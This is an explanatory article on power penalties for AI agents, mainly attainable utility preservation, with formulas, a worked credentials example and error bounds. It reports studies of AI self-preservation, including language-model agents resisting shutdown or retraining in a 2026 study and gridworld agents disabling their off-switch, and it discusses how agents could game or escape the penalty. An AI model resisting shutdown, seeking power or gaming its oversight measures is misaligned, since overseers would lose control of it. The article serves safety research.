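# Power penalties computed from an AI agent's own world model and value estimates

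## How a power penalty is computed from the agent's own estimates

A power penalty is an amount that designers subtract from an AI agent's reward in proportion to how much an action changes the agent's power, meaning its ability to achieve a wide range of goals. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The agent can still do its job, but it loses reward for doing it in a way that leaves it far more or far less capable than it would otherwise have been. The best-known version, attainable utility preservation (AUP), dates from 2019.

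Outside toy environments, nobody can give the agent a measurement of its true power. The penalty is therefore usually based on the agent's learned predictions of what its actions lead to and its learned estimates of how well it could then pursue various goals.

### Agents, values and world models

Researchers usually describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function, a reward function and a discount factor. The transition function gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. At each step, the agent observes the state and picks an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a numerical reward. OpenAI's *Key Concepts in RL* describes the agent's goal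 as maximizing its cumulative reward, or return. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and a policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return.

The discount factor, γ, lies between 0 and 1 and reduces the value of later rewards. A reward k steps away is multiplied by γ^k. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps away is worth about 0.35. With γ = 0.996, the default in the first AUP experiments, it is worth about 0.96. This matters for measuring power because γ determines how much an ability counts when its rewards arrive late.

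In this literature a goal is simply a reward function. For each goal there is a Q-function, which gives the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* now and then pursues that goal as well as it can:

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

Here *s′* is the next state. The formula is recursive because the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. An agent can keep Q-functions for many goals at once, one for its actual task and others for auxiliary goals. Nobody will ever ask it to pursue the auxiliary goals, which serve only to measure what the agent could do.

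An agent can learn Q-values directly from experience, without an explicit model of its environment. Or it can learn a world model, which predicts what follows from each action, and plan by simulating sequences of actions in it. Power penalties also need a no-op, an action in which the agent does nothing. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) defines the no-op as having the same effect as switching the agent off for one step.

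### Why anyone would penalize power

Power helps with almost any goal. An agent with no money, access or running hardware can do little to pursue its objective, so hard optimization of nearly any objective favours keeping these resources. This is the instrumental convergence thesis. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a version of it for Markov decision processes with certain symmetries, where most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options available. Such symmetries are common where somebody can shut the agent down.

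The argument works roughly by counting reward functions. Suppose one action leads to shutdown, and another leads to a larger branch whose possible futures include a copy of the shutdown branch as well as others. For any reward function under which shutdown is best, swapping the rewards of matching states produces one under which the larger branch is best. Some reward functions that favour the larger branch have no such counterpart that favours shutdown. The theorems cover optimal policies in finite, fully observable environments, and Turner and colleagues caution that their results do not prove that a superintelligent agent would seek power.

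*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 current language models as agents with access to software tools. In each scenario, a simulated user left the agent to decide something that affected the agent itself, such as whether to accept shutdown. In 26.4% of episodes, the agent acted to prevent, delay or reverse its own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining. The rate was highest, at 69%, for decisions about giving up access or compute, which are the closest to power in the sense used here. The researchers designed the scenarios to put agents under pressure, so the rates do not carry over to ordinary use. Rates also varied by model, from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which suggests that the behaviour depends heavily on how a developer trains a model.

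Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, grants that power is useful for many goals but denies that agents will therefore pursue it to a catastrophic degree, because agents weigh several goals against each other. Money would serve many of his own goals, he writes, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. He argues that neither the informal arguments nor the theorem of Turner, Smith and colleagues shows that power's usefulness would lead agents to pursue it that far. This is a serious objection to confident forecasts of AI takeover. It is a weaker objection to a power penalty, since the case for a penalty assumes only that an agent with an imperfect objective will sometimes take more power than its task requires.

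A power penalty is meant to give an agent something close to Thorstad's scruples about the bank. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) raises the possibility of an agent with an aversion to power-seeking, which would hold back even when seeking power maximizes expected utility. A power penalty is a deliberate attempt to create that aversion. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) lists "power aversion" as a research area and suggests that models could estimate power and apply a penalty for seeking it. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) favors limits on impact and power because they might be achievable, while nobody yet knows how to align a very intelligent agent with human interests.

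### Putting a number on power

To penalize power one has to measure it, and there is more than one candidate. Turner and colleagues, in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, start from the view that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. The optimal value of a state for a goal R, written V*, is the best expected return on R that the agent could get from there. Averaging this over many goals gives a measure of general ability, which they adjust slightly:

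$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

𝒟 is the distribution of goals. The subtraction removes the reward for the agent's current state, which it can't control, and the fraction in front keeps POWER from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose each state's reward is an independent random draw between 0 and 1. In a dead end such as shutdown, the agent can only receive that state's reward, which averages 1/2, so POWER is 1/2. If the agent can either stay where it is or move to one neighboring state and stay there, it gets the larger of two draws, which averages 2/3, so POWER is 2/3. These values depend on which goals are included in the average. If the only goal is to be in the off state, the off state has the highest POWER.

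Empowerment does not depend on the agent's goals. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) defines it as the channel capacity between an agent's actions and its later sensor readings, which is the maximum information, in bits, that the agent could send to its own future observations by choosing its actions. In a deterministic world, this is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes the agent can bring about, so an agent with four reachable outcomes has an empowerment of two bits, and one whose actions change nothing it can perceive has an empowerment of zero. Salge and colleagues add that an agent computes only an approximation of its empowerment, which the quality of its world model can skew. Before AUP, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) suggested adding a penalty on empowerment to the objective, to keep agents out of positions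 where they could easily do damage.

Higher empowerment does not always mean a greater ability to attain goals. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) constructs environments in which empowerment is higher with an interface that gives great influence over details that matter to no goal than with one that lets its user attain every goal. In the paper's simulations of random environments, the measures compared were correlated but agreed on the best state only about half the time, so the choice of measure for the penalty matters.

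Relative reachability, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues introduced, asks which states the agent can still get to. The reachability of a state *x* is 1 if the agent is already there, 0 if it can never get there, and in between it falls with the number of steps the best route takes. The measure compares the agent's actual state *s* with a baseline state *s′*, usually the one that would have followed from doing nothing, and averages the losses over all states:

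$$d(s;s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{x}\max\big(\text{Reach}(s';x) - \text{Reach}(s;x),\; 0\big)$$

One test environment has a box in the agent's way. Pushing the box into a corner makes every state with the box elsewhere permanently unreachable, while pushing it sideways rules out far fewer states, so the push into the corner gets a larger penalty. The maximum in the formula discards increases in reachability, so an agent can gain any number of options without penalty. The formula is therefore adequate for discouraging an agent from breaking vases, but poor at discouraging it from pursuing power.

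### The AUP formula

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposed attainable utility preservation (AUP) as a remedy for side effects, the damage an agent does because its reward function leaves something out. A factory robot that wrecks an expensive machine becomes less able to do many things, probably including what its designers should have asked for. If the robot keeps its abilities roughly the same, the designers can correct the reward later and still have a working factory.

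The designers choose a set of auxiliary goals, each with its own Q-function Q_i, and write ∅ for the no-op. The penalty adds up, goal by goal, how far the action moves the agent's attainable utility (the best expected score it could reach on that goal) away from where doing nothing would leave it:

$$\text{PENALTY}(s,a) = \sum_i \left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|$$

$$\text{SCALE}(s) = \sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)$$

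$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda \cdot \frac{\text{PENALTY}(s,a)}{\text{SCALE}(s)}$$

The agent then learns to maximize R_AUP in place of the original reward R.

The absolute value bars make this a penalty on power because they penalize the agent for becoming more able as well as for becoming less able. Turner and colleagues explain why gains must count with an example about shutdown. An agent predicts that its operators will switch it off if it does nothing. If it hid in the factory instead, it would keep all its abilities, and every Q_i would be higher than under shutdown. A penalty on losses alone would not penalize hiding. In their gridworlds (small grid-shaped test environments), the versions that counted only losses did disable the off-switch.

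AUP still does not exactly penalize the change in POWER. It adds up the absolute change in the agent's ability to achieve each goal, so an action that raises two abilities and lowers two others by the same amount is penalized even though the agent's average ability has not changed.

The size of a reward is arbitrary, so the penalty is divided by SCALE. If all the auxiliary rewards are multiplied by ten, PENALTY and SCALE both grow tenfold and their ratio stays the same. Using the sum of no-op values as SCALE requires positive auxiliary rewards; otherwise, designers can divide by the penalty of some mild action. Dividing by SCALE also makes λ easier to interpret. An action that ends the episode reduces every auxiliary value to zero, so its PENALTY equals SCALE and the agent's reward falls by exactly λ. In the gridworlds, reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 and ended the episode, so the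 agent never finished when λ was above 1. Turner and colleagues loosely describe λ as the designer's belief about how badly specified the reward might be.

Some papers use variants of the formula. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) applied AUP to SafeLife, a much larger game based on Conway's Game of Life. They averaged over the auxiliary goals and dropped SCALE. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) kept the sum of absolute differences but replaced the Q-values with scores from outside overseers.

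### A maintenance agent

In this example, an agent maintains a company's computer systems and has one decision to make. It can do nothing, for no reward; do its job with an ordinary account, for a reward of 0.6; or take administrator credentials, which are available only at this step and would let it do the job better, for a reward of 1.0. The designers have set λ to 1 and chosen four auxiliary goals. The true attainable values are as follows.

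| Action | Reward | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Goal 3 | Goal 4 | PENALTY | PENALTY / SCALE | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary account | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Take credentials | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

SCALE is the sum of the first row's values, 2.0. Doing the ordinary job slightly reduces the agent's ability to achieve the second goal, so PENALTY is 0.1 and the scaled penalty is 0.05. Taking the credentials raises every value, by 0.4 on three goals and 0.3 on the fourth, so PENALTY is 1.5 and the scaled penalty is 0.75. Without a penalty, the agent would take the credentials, since 1.0 is greater than 0.6. With the penalty, it does the ordinary job, which scores 0.55 compared with 0.25 for taking the credentials.

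The agent behaves as the designers want for any λ from about 0.57 to 12, not just at λ = 1. Below that range, the penalty is too weak and the agent takes the credentials. Above it, even the ordinary job's small penalty outweighs its value, so the agent does nothing.

The agent's choice does depend on how SCALE is computed. If every auxiliary value in the table were 0.5 higher, the differences would stay the same, but SCALE would double to 4.0. The credentials would then score 0.625 against 0.575 for the ordinary job, and the agent would take the credentials. Dividing by the no-op values cancels a change of units but not a constant added to every value. Turner and colleagues prove that neither change affects the AUP reward when SCALE is the penalty of some reference action.

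The offer has to be open "at this step only" because a Q-value assumes the agent will act as well as it can from the next step on. If the offer stayed open, the value of doing nothing now would include the value of taking the credentials a moment later, and the measured difference between doing nothing and taking them now would nearly vanish.

### Learning the values alongside the policy

Nobody gives the agent such a table. In *Conservative Agency* the agent learns the auxiliary Q-functions while it learns its task, by the standard Q-learning update. After each step, in which the agent took action *a* in state *s* and arrived in *s′*, it goes through all the auxiliary goals, and the AUP objective as well, and does the same two things for each. It first forms a target:

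$$Q' = R_i(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_i(s',a')$$

Then it moves its current estimate part of the way there, by a fraction α, the learning rate:

$$Q_i(s,a) \leftarrow Q_i(s,a) + \alpha\,\big(Q' - Q_i(s,a)\big)$$

For an auxiliary goal, R_i is that goal's own reward. For the AUP objective, it is R_AUP, which the agent computes from its current auxiliary estimates. Because the target uses the best next action, regardless of which action the agent takes next, the agent can use the same experience to learn estimates for every goal. It never has to pursue an auxiliary goal to estimate how well it could do so.

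Suppose the maintenance agent takes the credentials in a training episode, with α at 0.5 and γ at 0.9. The step brings no reward on the first auxiliary goal, and the agent already correctly estimates the best value it can get from the new state as 1.0. The target is then 0 + 0.9 × 1.0 = 0.9, which is the true value of taking the credentials. The agent's estimate starts at zero and rises to 0.45 after one such step, 0.675 after two and about 0.79 after three. The no-op value is 0.5, so after the first update this goal adds only 0.05 to the penalty for taking the credentials, when it should add 0.4. Because the penalty changes with the estimates, the reward the agent is learning to maximize also changes during training.

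Turner and colleagues prove that the penalized reward, R_AUP, eventually converges. Q-learning converges for each auxiliary goal if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. PENALTY and SCALE are sums of those values, so they converge too, as does R_AUP if SCALE stays above zero. From then on the agent faces a fixed reward. The proof assumes a finite environment and unlimited experience. In the gridworld experiments, the agent had 6,000 episodes and acted at random for the first 4,000 to learn the auxiliary values. By default it tracked 30 randomly generated goals, though five were enough in the environment where the researchers varied the number. For SafeLife, by contrast, they trained the auxiliary network first and held it fixed while the agent learned its task.

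### What the agent supplies

People choose λ and the form of the penalty, but most of the numbers that go into the formula come from the agent's own estimates.

The goals may also be learned from the agent's own experience. In the gridworlds, which had only a few dozen states, the researchers could give each state a random reward between 0 and 1 for each goal. SafeLife has billions of states, so Turner and colleagues had the agent explore at random, trained an encoder on 100,000 of the resulting frames to compress each one into a single number, and used that number as the auxiliary reward. The abilities that the penalty measured therefore depended on which features the encoder had learned.

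Computing the penalty also requires predictions of an action's consequences. A planning agent gets these by simulating the action in its world model. For an agent without an explicit model, the predictions are implicit in its Q-values, which average over what tended to happen after each action. The planning agents in *Conservative Agency* had perfect models and looked nine steps ahead, an advantage that an agent in a company's computer systems would not have.

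The no-op forecast usually concerns an action the agent does not go on to take. Every term in PENALTY subtracts this forecast, so it affects the penalty for every other action. The same no-op values make up SCALE, so they also determine how heavily each unit of change is penalized.

Finally, the agent has to estimate the attainable values themselves. The formula uses the optimal Q-function of each auxiliary goal, which gives the return that the best possible policy would get. The agent has only a learned approximation, which Turner and colleagues describe as a stand-in for the optimal one. The maintenance agent turned down the credentials in a calculation that used true values. In deployment, it would have to fill in every cell for the four goals from its own estimates, and the ordinary job would score higher only if the scaled penalty it computed for the credentials stayed above 0.45.

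## Real power and the power an agent believes it has

An agent that computes its own power penalty relies on its beliefs about what it could do. "Beliefs" here means only the expectations about the world that its learned model encodes. These beliefs can be wrong about the agent's real power, but "real power" is ambiguous, and one of its meanings is of little use for a penalty.

### Three kinds of attainable value

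Suppose a person is standing in front of a locked safe. The combination is three numbers from 0 to 99, so there are a million possibilities. The person could make the hand movements that would open the safe in ten seconds, but they don't know which movements those are. Trying every combination at that speed would take about 116 days. The person also has a belief about whether they can open the safe, and that belief may be mistaken.

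These correspond to three quantities. For a goal *i* and a situation *s*:

$$V^*_i(s) = \max_\pi V^\pi_i(s), \qquad V^{\pi_i}_i(s), \qquad \hat V_i(s)$$

The first is the best that any policy could achieve in the real world, including one that dials the right numbers by luck. The second is what this agent would achieve if it pursued the goal with its present knowledge and skill, where π_i is the policy it would follow. The third is what the agent's model predicts it would achieve. The first two are facts about the world, so both are versions of objective power, while the third is subjective power. The second can never exceed the first, but the third can be higher or lower than either.

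Suppose the goal pays 1 when the safe opens, and each failed attempt multiplies the value of what remains by 0.99.

| Person | Ideal policy | Own skills | Own belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the combination | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Doesn't know it, and realizes this | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Is certain of a wrong combination, and would search after it failed | 1 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| Has the right combination but thinks the lock is broken, so wouldn't try | 1 | 0 | 0 |

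If the person in the second row finds a note with the combination on it, the last two values rise to 1. The ideal value doesn't change, so a penalty based on it would be zero for finding the note.

This is awkward because the formal definition of POWER in Turner and colleagues' theorems uses the ideal value. An administrator password is also a combination that an agent can type. The ideal policy for almost any agent with a network connection includes typing the right passwords, so the agent's ideal power is very high before it has done anything, and taking credentials adds little. The "true" values of 0.5 and 0.9 for the maintenance agent depend on the unstated assumption that it won't type the right passwords by luck. Designers usually have in mind the second quantity, what this agent's skills could achieve.

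In the small AUP gridworlds, the distinction hardly mattered because the agent could explore enough to bring its estimates close to the optimal values. Success there is little evidence of success in a setting where the three quantities differ.

### Knowing that one can and knowing how

Logicians and philosophers have worked on the safe problem for decades. Moore (1977), in *Reasoning About Knowledge and Action*, combined a logic of knowledge with a logic of actions and applied it to opening safes. In Moore's definition, an agent can bring about a result if there is some action that the agent knows would produce it. The person at the safe knows that some combination works but not which one, so by this definition they can't open it. Moore (1985), in *A Formal Theory Of Knowledge and Action*, applies the same point to planning, where an agent has to check that it has the information to carry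 out a plan as well as the physical prerequisites.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats an ability as a power that relates an agent to an action, so speaking French is an ability but understanding it is not. Whether someone who doesn't know the safe's combination is able to open it depends largely on how one describes the action. They can turn the dial to 31, 7 and 64, and if those are the right numbers, that same movement is opening the safe. Duijf, Broersen and colleagues, in *Doing without action types*, say that such a person has the causal ability but lacks the epistemic one, because they don't know which of their actions guarantees the result. Kuncová, Broersen and colleagues (2025), in *Ability and knowledge*, stress that someone can know that they can guarantee a result without knowing how.

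In a naval example from *Intelligence in Strategic Games* (2019), the British have a strategy that would save a convoy after they receive an intelligence report. They know that they have one, but they don't know what it is. The paper counts a group as having strategic power only if it has a strategy, knows that it has one and knows which one it is.

Another part of this literature uses "subjective" and "objective" in a sense that is easy to confuse with their use for AI agents. In *Fixpoint Approximation of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* (2016), a group has objective ability if some strategy succeeds from the actual state, and subjective ability if one strategy succeeds from every state the group considers possible. A bridge player, for example, has the subjective ability to win only if one line of play wins against every hand the opponents might hold. Subjective ability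 implies objective ability if the actual state is among those considered possible, as it must be when these are the states the players can't rule out from what they know. This implication can fail for an agent with a learned world model, because the model may give almost no probability to the agent's actual state. The agent may then believe it has abilities that it lacks.

The political philosopher Peter Morriss distinguishes ability, which is what someone could do given suitable conditions, from ableness, which is what they can do as things stand. A pianist on a train has the ability to play a sonata but not the ableness. The distinction concerns circumstances rather than knowledge. AUP measures something closer to ableness, since each Q-value starts from the agent's current state. Morriss also warns against the "vehicle fallacy" of reducing power to resources. Dowding (2008), in *Power,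 Capability and Ableness*, replies that this is no fallacy if one measures resources relationally, since the power of money depends on how others' money is distributed. Similarly, an administrator account gives an agent less power if fifty other people can revoke it. Counting an agent's accounts and processors would therefore be a crude substitute for estimating what it could attain.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney gives examples of both kinds of power. The paper treats power as the set of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) an agent can choose among. This power is relative to what the agent knows, since free information usually enlarges the set and never shrinks it, because the agent can always ignore what it learns. The paper also describes a group ordering pizza in which everyone would defer to any suggestion. Each diner therefore has absolute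 power over the toppings, even one who believes the others are stubborn and so might never use it.

### Shah's objection

In an online exchange with Turner, the AI researcher Rohin Shah pointed out a difficulty with penalizing subjective power. Turner had written in a series of essays that an event has an impact on an agent when it changes the agent's beliefs about how well it can get what it wants. For example, a tenant whose landlord is selling the flat feels the impact when the letter about the sale arrives, even if the sale is months away.

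Shah objected that in a deterministic world, nothing that happens changes an optimal agent's estimate of how well it will do, because it has a correct model and knows what it will do. If impact means a change in that estimate, the agent can take over a data center without any impact on itself, since it expected to do so all along. Shah saw two ways in which practical versions of AUP try to avoid this problem, and disliked both. One is to use a proxy for power, which an agent can game. The other is to measure power relative to a "dumber" set of beliefs than the agent's own, which gives up the benefit of the agent's understanding of the world.

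Turner agreed and extended the point to environments with randomness. Suppose an agent has asked for administrator access and thinks there is a 50% chance of approval. Its attainable utility for some goal is 0.9 with access and 0.5 without, so its estimate before the reply is 0.7. The reply will raise or lower the estimate by 0.2 with equal probability, so the average change is zero. The average change is always zero for an optimal agent with correct probabilities, which Turner calls the conservation of expected attainable utility.

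Turner then asked what an agent's gain in power is relative to. In a sense, the agent always had the power, and onlookers just realize it. This made Turner more pessimistic about finding a clean formal version of "don't gain power". Turner still thought the formal definition of power was right, but suspected that people use some rough heuristic when they judge that somebody else has gained power. Shah suggested studying worlds with several agents, where an agent can't be "larger" than its environment and so can't have perfectly calibrated beliefs about what will happen.

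### Why a gain needs a baseline

The core of Turner's question takes two lines of algebra. The value of a situation for goal *i* is the value of the best action available there:

$$V_i(s) = \max_{a} Q_i(s,a) \quad\Rightarrow\quad Q_i(s,a) - V_i(s) \le 0 \ \text{ for every action } a$$

No action can leave the agent better placed for a goal than it already was, because its position already included the option of taking the best action. The inequality also holds for mistaken estimates, as long as the agent computes its estimate of V_i as the maximum of its own Q-values. The maintenance agent's value for the first goal rises from 0.9 just before it gets the credentials to 1.0 once it holds them, but only because there is one less step of delay to discount.

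A gain appears when one subtracts something smaller than V_i, such as the value of doing nothing:

$$Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing) \;\le\; V_i(s) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)$$

The right-hand side is how much the agent loses on goal *i* by waiting one step, so the gain AUP measures can never exceed that loss. This is why the maintenance agent's offer had to be open at only one step.

The choice of baseline can reverse the penalty's effect. With the no-op as the baseline, the maintenance agent's unscaled penalty is 1.5 for taking the credentials and 0.1 for using the ordinary account. If the designers instead used V_i, on the plausible ground that it represents what the agent could already do, the penalty would push the agent towards taking the credentials. It would be 0 for taking them, 1.5 for doing nothing and 1.6 for using the ordinary account, because the last two options pass up an offer whose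 value is included in V_i.

Shah's objection is strongest for the agent's own goal. An optimal agent always picks the best action for that goal, so the action's Q-value equals V at every step and the change is zero. The objection is weaker for an unrelated auxiliary goal, because the agent chooses its actions for other reasons and they will often be bad for that goal. For example, an agent that pushes a box into a corner on the way to its target loses options even if it foresees the loss perfectly.

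So measuring losses on auxiliary goals requires neither a surprise nor a no-op, but measuring gains does require a baseline such as the no-op. A power penalty is mainly meant to discourage gains.

### Abilities of an agent with another goal

A commenter on Turner's essays objected to the auxiliary goals themselves. An auxiliary Q-value measures how much the agent could attain if someone replaced its goal with goal *i* and left the rest of the agent unchanged, which nobody is going to do. This value depends on the action only because the agent's design happens to keep its goal in a separate, replaceable part. An agent under pressure to reduce its penalty could rebuild itself without that part. Replacing the goal would then not change its behaviour, and the auxiliary values would no longer track what the agent can do for itself.

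How much this matters depends on how the agent computes Q_i. In ordinary Q-learning, the maximum in the formula is over the actions available to the agent's body, and the calculation involves no surgery. An agent that rewrote its own code would lower the values only if its model treated that code as part of the world. The objection is serious for an agent that reasons about its own software, because the penalty measures the power of a hypothetical agent, and the real agent decides what would be available to it.

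Turner replied that the version under discussion had no separate auxiliary goal. It penalized changes in the agent's ability to earn its own primary reward, compared with doing nothing (the no-op). This removes the hypothetical agent, but the penalty now measures ability on the one goal for which Shah's objection is strongest. An optimal agent changes its attainable utility for its own goal only by doing nothing, so the penalty depends entirely on the no-op.

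### Separating beliefs from outcomes

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) distinguish the believed value from the actual value, although they measure human power. They design a robot that tries to increase that power without knowing or guessing what anyone wants. A goal in their framework is an event that a person might want to bring about, so a goal's value is the probability of attaining it.

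The robot computes two values for each person and goal. The first, V^m, is its model of the person's own cautious assessment, which assumes that the robot will respond with the worst action it hasn't publicly ruled out. The robot uses V^m to predict what the person will do, and it allows for habit and error. The second, V^e, is the robot's estimate of how likely the person is to attain the goal, given that predicted behaviour and what the robot really plans to do. Only V^e goes into the measure of power:

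$$W_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} V^e_h(s,g)^{\zeta}$$

Here *g* runs over the possible goals, and the exponent ζ, which they set to 2 in their experiment, favours reliable outcomes.

In their two-button example, which is similar to the safe example, a person wants the robot to do either task A or task B. The robot privately plans to do A if they press one button and B if they press the other. With unlabelled buttons, the person can only guess, so each V^e is 1/2, the sum of their squares is 1/2 and the person's power is −1 bit. If the robot labels the buttons and the person never makes mistakes, each V^e is 1 and their power is 1 bit. The buttons and the robot's responses are the same in both cases, so the ideal policy would do equally well. The two-bit difference comes entirely from what the person knows. If the robot does A without asking, the person's power is 0 bits, which is higher than with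 the unlabelled buttons.

V^e therefore estimates the second of the three quantities, what a person could achieve with their own skills. It also falls when someone has more options than they can handle. A robot maximizing empowerment would offer a person as many options as possible, whereas this one would stop at about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β measures the person's rationality. For β = 3 and ζ = 2, that is about 19 options.

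A person's beliefs can also affect what they are able to do. Heitzig and Potham describe a person who repeatedly chooses, imperfectly, between an action that earns a reward and one that leads to a dead end. At one level of rationality, their equations have three solutions, in which the person makes the good choice with probability about 0.52, 0.59 or 0.72. In the most pessimistic solution, the person sees little difference between the actions, so they choose carelessly and do badly, which confirms their pessimism. Even an evaluator with a perfect model of the world would have to decide which solution to use when measuring the person's power.

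The separation has limits, because V^e is still the robot's own estimate. Heitzig and Potham warn that flaws in how the world model is trained could lead to wishful thinking, with "convenient" but inaccurate models, particularly of how people behave. The robot might also give people false beliefs about one another if that would raise V^e. The only experiment was a small gridworld with one simulated person behind a locked door. In all five training runs the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This shows that the computation can work in a simple case, but not what happens when the robot's model is wrong.

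### Which kind of power to penalize

The argument for penalizing subjective power is that an agent's choices depend on the power it believes it has. Whether an agent has a reason to take a set of credentials for the sake of power depends on whether it believes they are valuable, even if it is wrong. A planning agent can only respond to a penalty that it predicts. Subjective power can also be calculated from estimates the agent already computes.

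This argument is weaker for training than for planning. If trainers had a better measure of power than the agent's own, they could use it to subtract a penalty from the reward after each step. Reinforcement learning would then make actions that gain power less likely, even if the agent hadn't known it was gaining power.

The argument for penalizing objective power is that it determines how much harm the agent can do. Suppose the maintenance agent copies a configuration file containing an access key. It believes the key is ordinary, but the key gives administrator access. The agent's estimates don't change, so the penalty is zero. A week later, the agent learns from a log message what the key does. Every Q_i rises, but the value of doing nothing rises by the same amount, because the agent holds the key either way. The penalty is therefore still zero, even though the agent has gained administrator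 access.

Overestimating power does less harm than underestimating it. An agent that overestimates what an expired key can do will refuse to touch it and may do its job less well. Objective power, meaning what the agent could achieve with its skills, is therefore a better target for the penalty than subjective power, meaning what the agent believes it could achieve. Subjective power is a substitute whose worst errors are underestimates. Testers can detect some underestimates by giving a copy of the agent an auxiliary goal in a closed test environment and comparing what it achieves with what it predicted. But the test won't detect that the agent underestimates a key if the copy makes the same mistake about what the key does.

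## Errors in learned value and empowerment estimates

An agent can underestimate its power because it hasn't learned enough. Suppose the maintenance agent has accurate values for doing nothing and for using the ordinary account, but little experience with administrator credentials. The true values of taking the credentials are 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 on the four auxiliary goals. The agent's estimates are 0.6, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.7, each only 0.1 above the value of doing nothing. PENALTY is therefore 0.4 instead of 1.5, and the scaled penalty is 0.20 instead of 0.75. Taking the credentials scores 0.80 and using the ordinary account scores 0.55, so the agent takes the credentials.

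The agent chooses the ordinary account only if the scaled penalty for the credentials is above 0.45, which is 60% of the true value of 0.75. Here the estimates capture 27% of the true change, so the agent chooses the credentials, even though it hasn't tampered with anything or looked for a loophole.

### How far off the penalty can be

The convergence proof in *Conservative Agency* contains a simple error bound. Each auxiliary goal contributes the difference between two Q-values. If every Q-value is within *e* of its correct value, each difference is within 2*e*, and taking the absolute value can't make that error larger. For *n* goals:

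$$\left|\widehat{\text{PENALTY}}(s,a) - \text{PENALTY}^*(s,a)\right| \le 2ne$$

The largest error in the maintenance agent's estimates was 0.3, so the bound allows PENALTY to be off by up to 2.4. It was off by 1.1. Much smaller errors can change the decision if they add up instead of cancelling. If every no-op value were 0.035 too high and every other value 0.035 too low, the credentials would score 0.430 and the ordinary account 0.422.

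Errors that the two Q-values share cancel in the subtraction, which gives some protection. But a shared overestimate still inflates SCALE, and the agent would take the credentials if that overestimate exceeded 0.375.

Turner and colleagues use this bound to prove convergence, because the error in PENALTY shrinks as Q-learning makes *e* smaller. But the proof relies on a finite environment and unlimited exploration, and it doesn't show how large *e* will be after a given amount of training.

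A company's computer network meets neither condition. Its files, logs and users keep changing, so the agent rarely sees exactly the same state twice, let alone tries every action there. The agent therefore needs a neural network to generalize between similar states, but updating the estimates for one state also changes the estimates for others. The proof covers only tables with a separate entry for each state-action pair.

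The proof also requires more accuracy when the horizon is longer. To bring the agent's final Q-values for the penalized reward within ε of their limit, it first requires R_AUP to be within ε(1 − γ)/2 of its own limit. With γ = 0.996 and ε = 0.1, that tolerance is 0.0002. Less accuracy may be enough in practice, but small errors in the penalty at each step can add up to a large error in the value of a long plan.

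### From model errors to value errors

An agent that plans with a world model gets its values by simulating the future, so errors in the model become errors in the values. The simulation lemma limits how large these can be. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it for one policy running in two environments, which here are the real world and the agent's model. With rewards between 0 and 1:

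$$\left|V^\pi(s) - \hat V^\pi(s)\right| \le \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here ε_R is the largest error in predicted reward, and ε_T is the largest total difference between the real and predicted probabilities of the next state. Half of ε_T is the share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states. The lemma holds for every policy, so it also bounds the error in the best attainable value.

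The factor 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon, roughly the number of future steps that matter. At γ = 0.996, the effective horizon and the largest possible value are both 250, and the square of the horizon is 62,500. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that errors in predicted transitions are therefore much more serious than errors in predicted reward.

For long horizons the formula overstates the danger. A model that misplaces 0.5% of the probability at each step gets a bound of 311, which is more than the largest possible value. Lobel and Parr trace this to the older proofs, which let the model misplace fresh probability at every step until the total exceeds 100%. For a model that predicts rewards perfectly and misplaces a share *m* of the probability at each step, their corrected bound works out as

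$$\left|V^\pi(s) - \hat V^\pi(s)\right| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{\gamma m}{1-\gamma+\gamma m}$$

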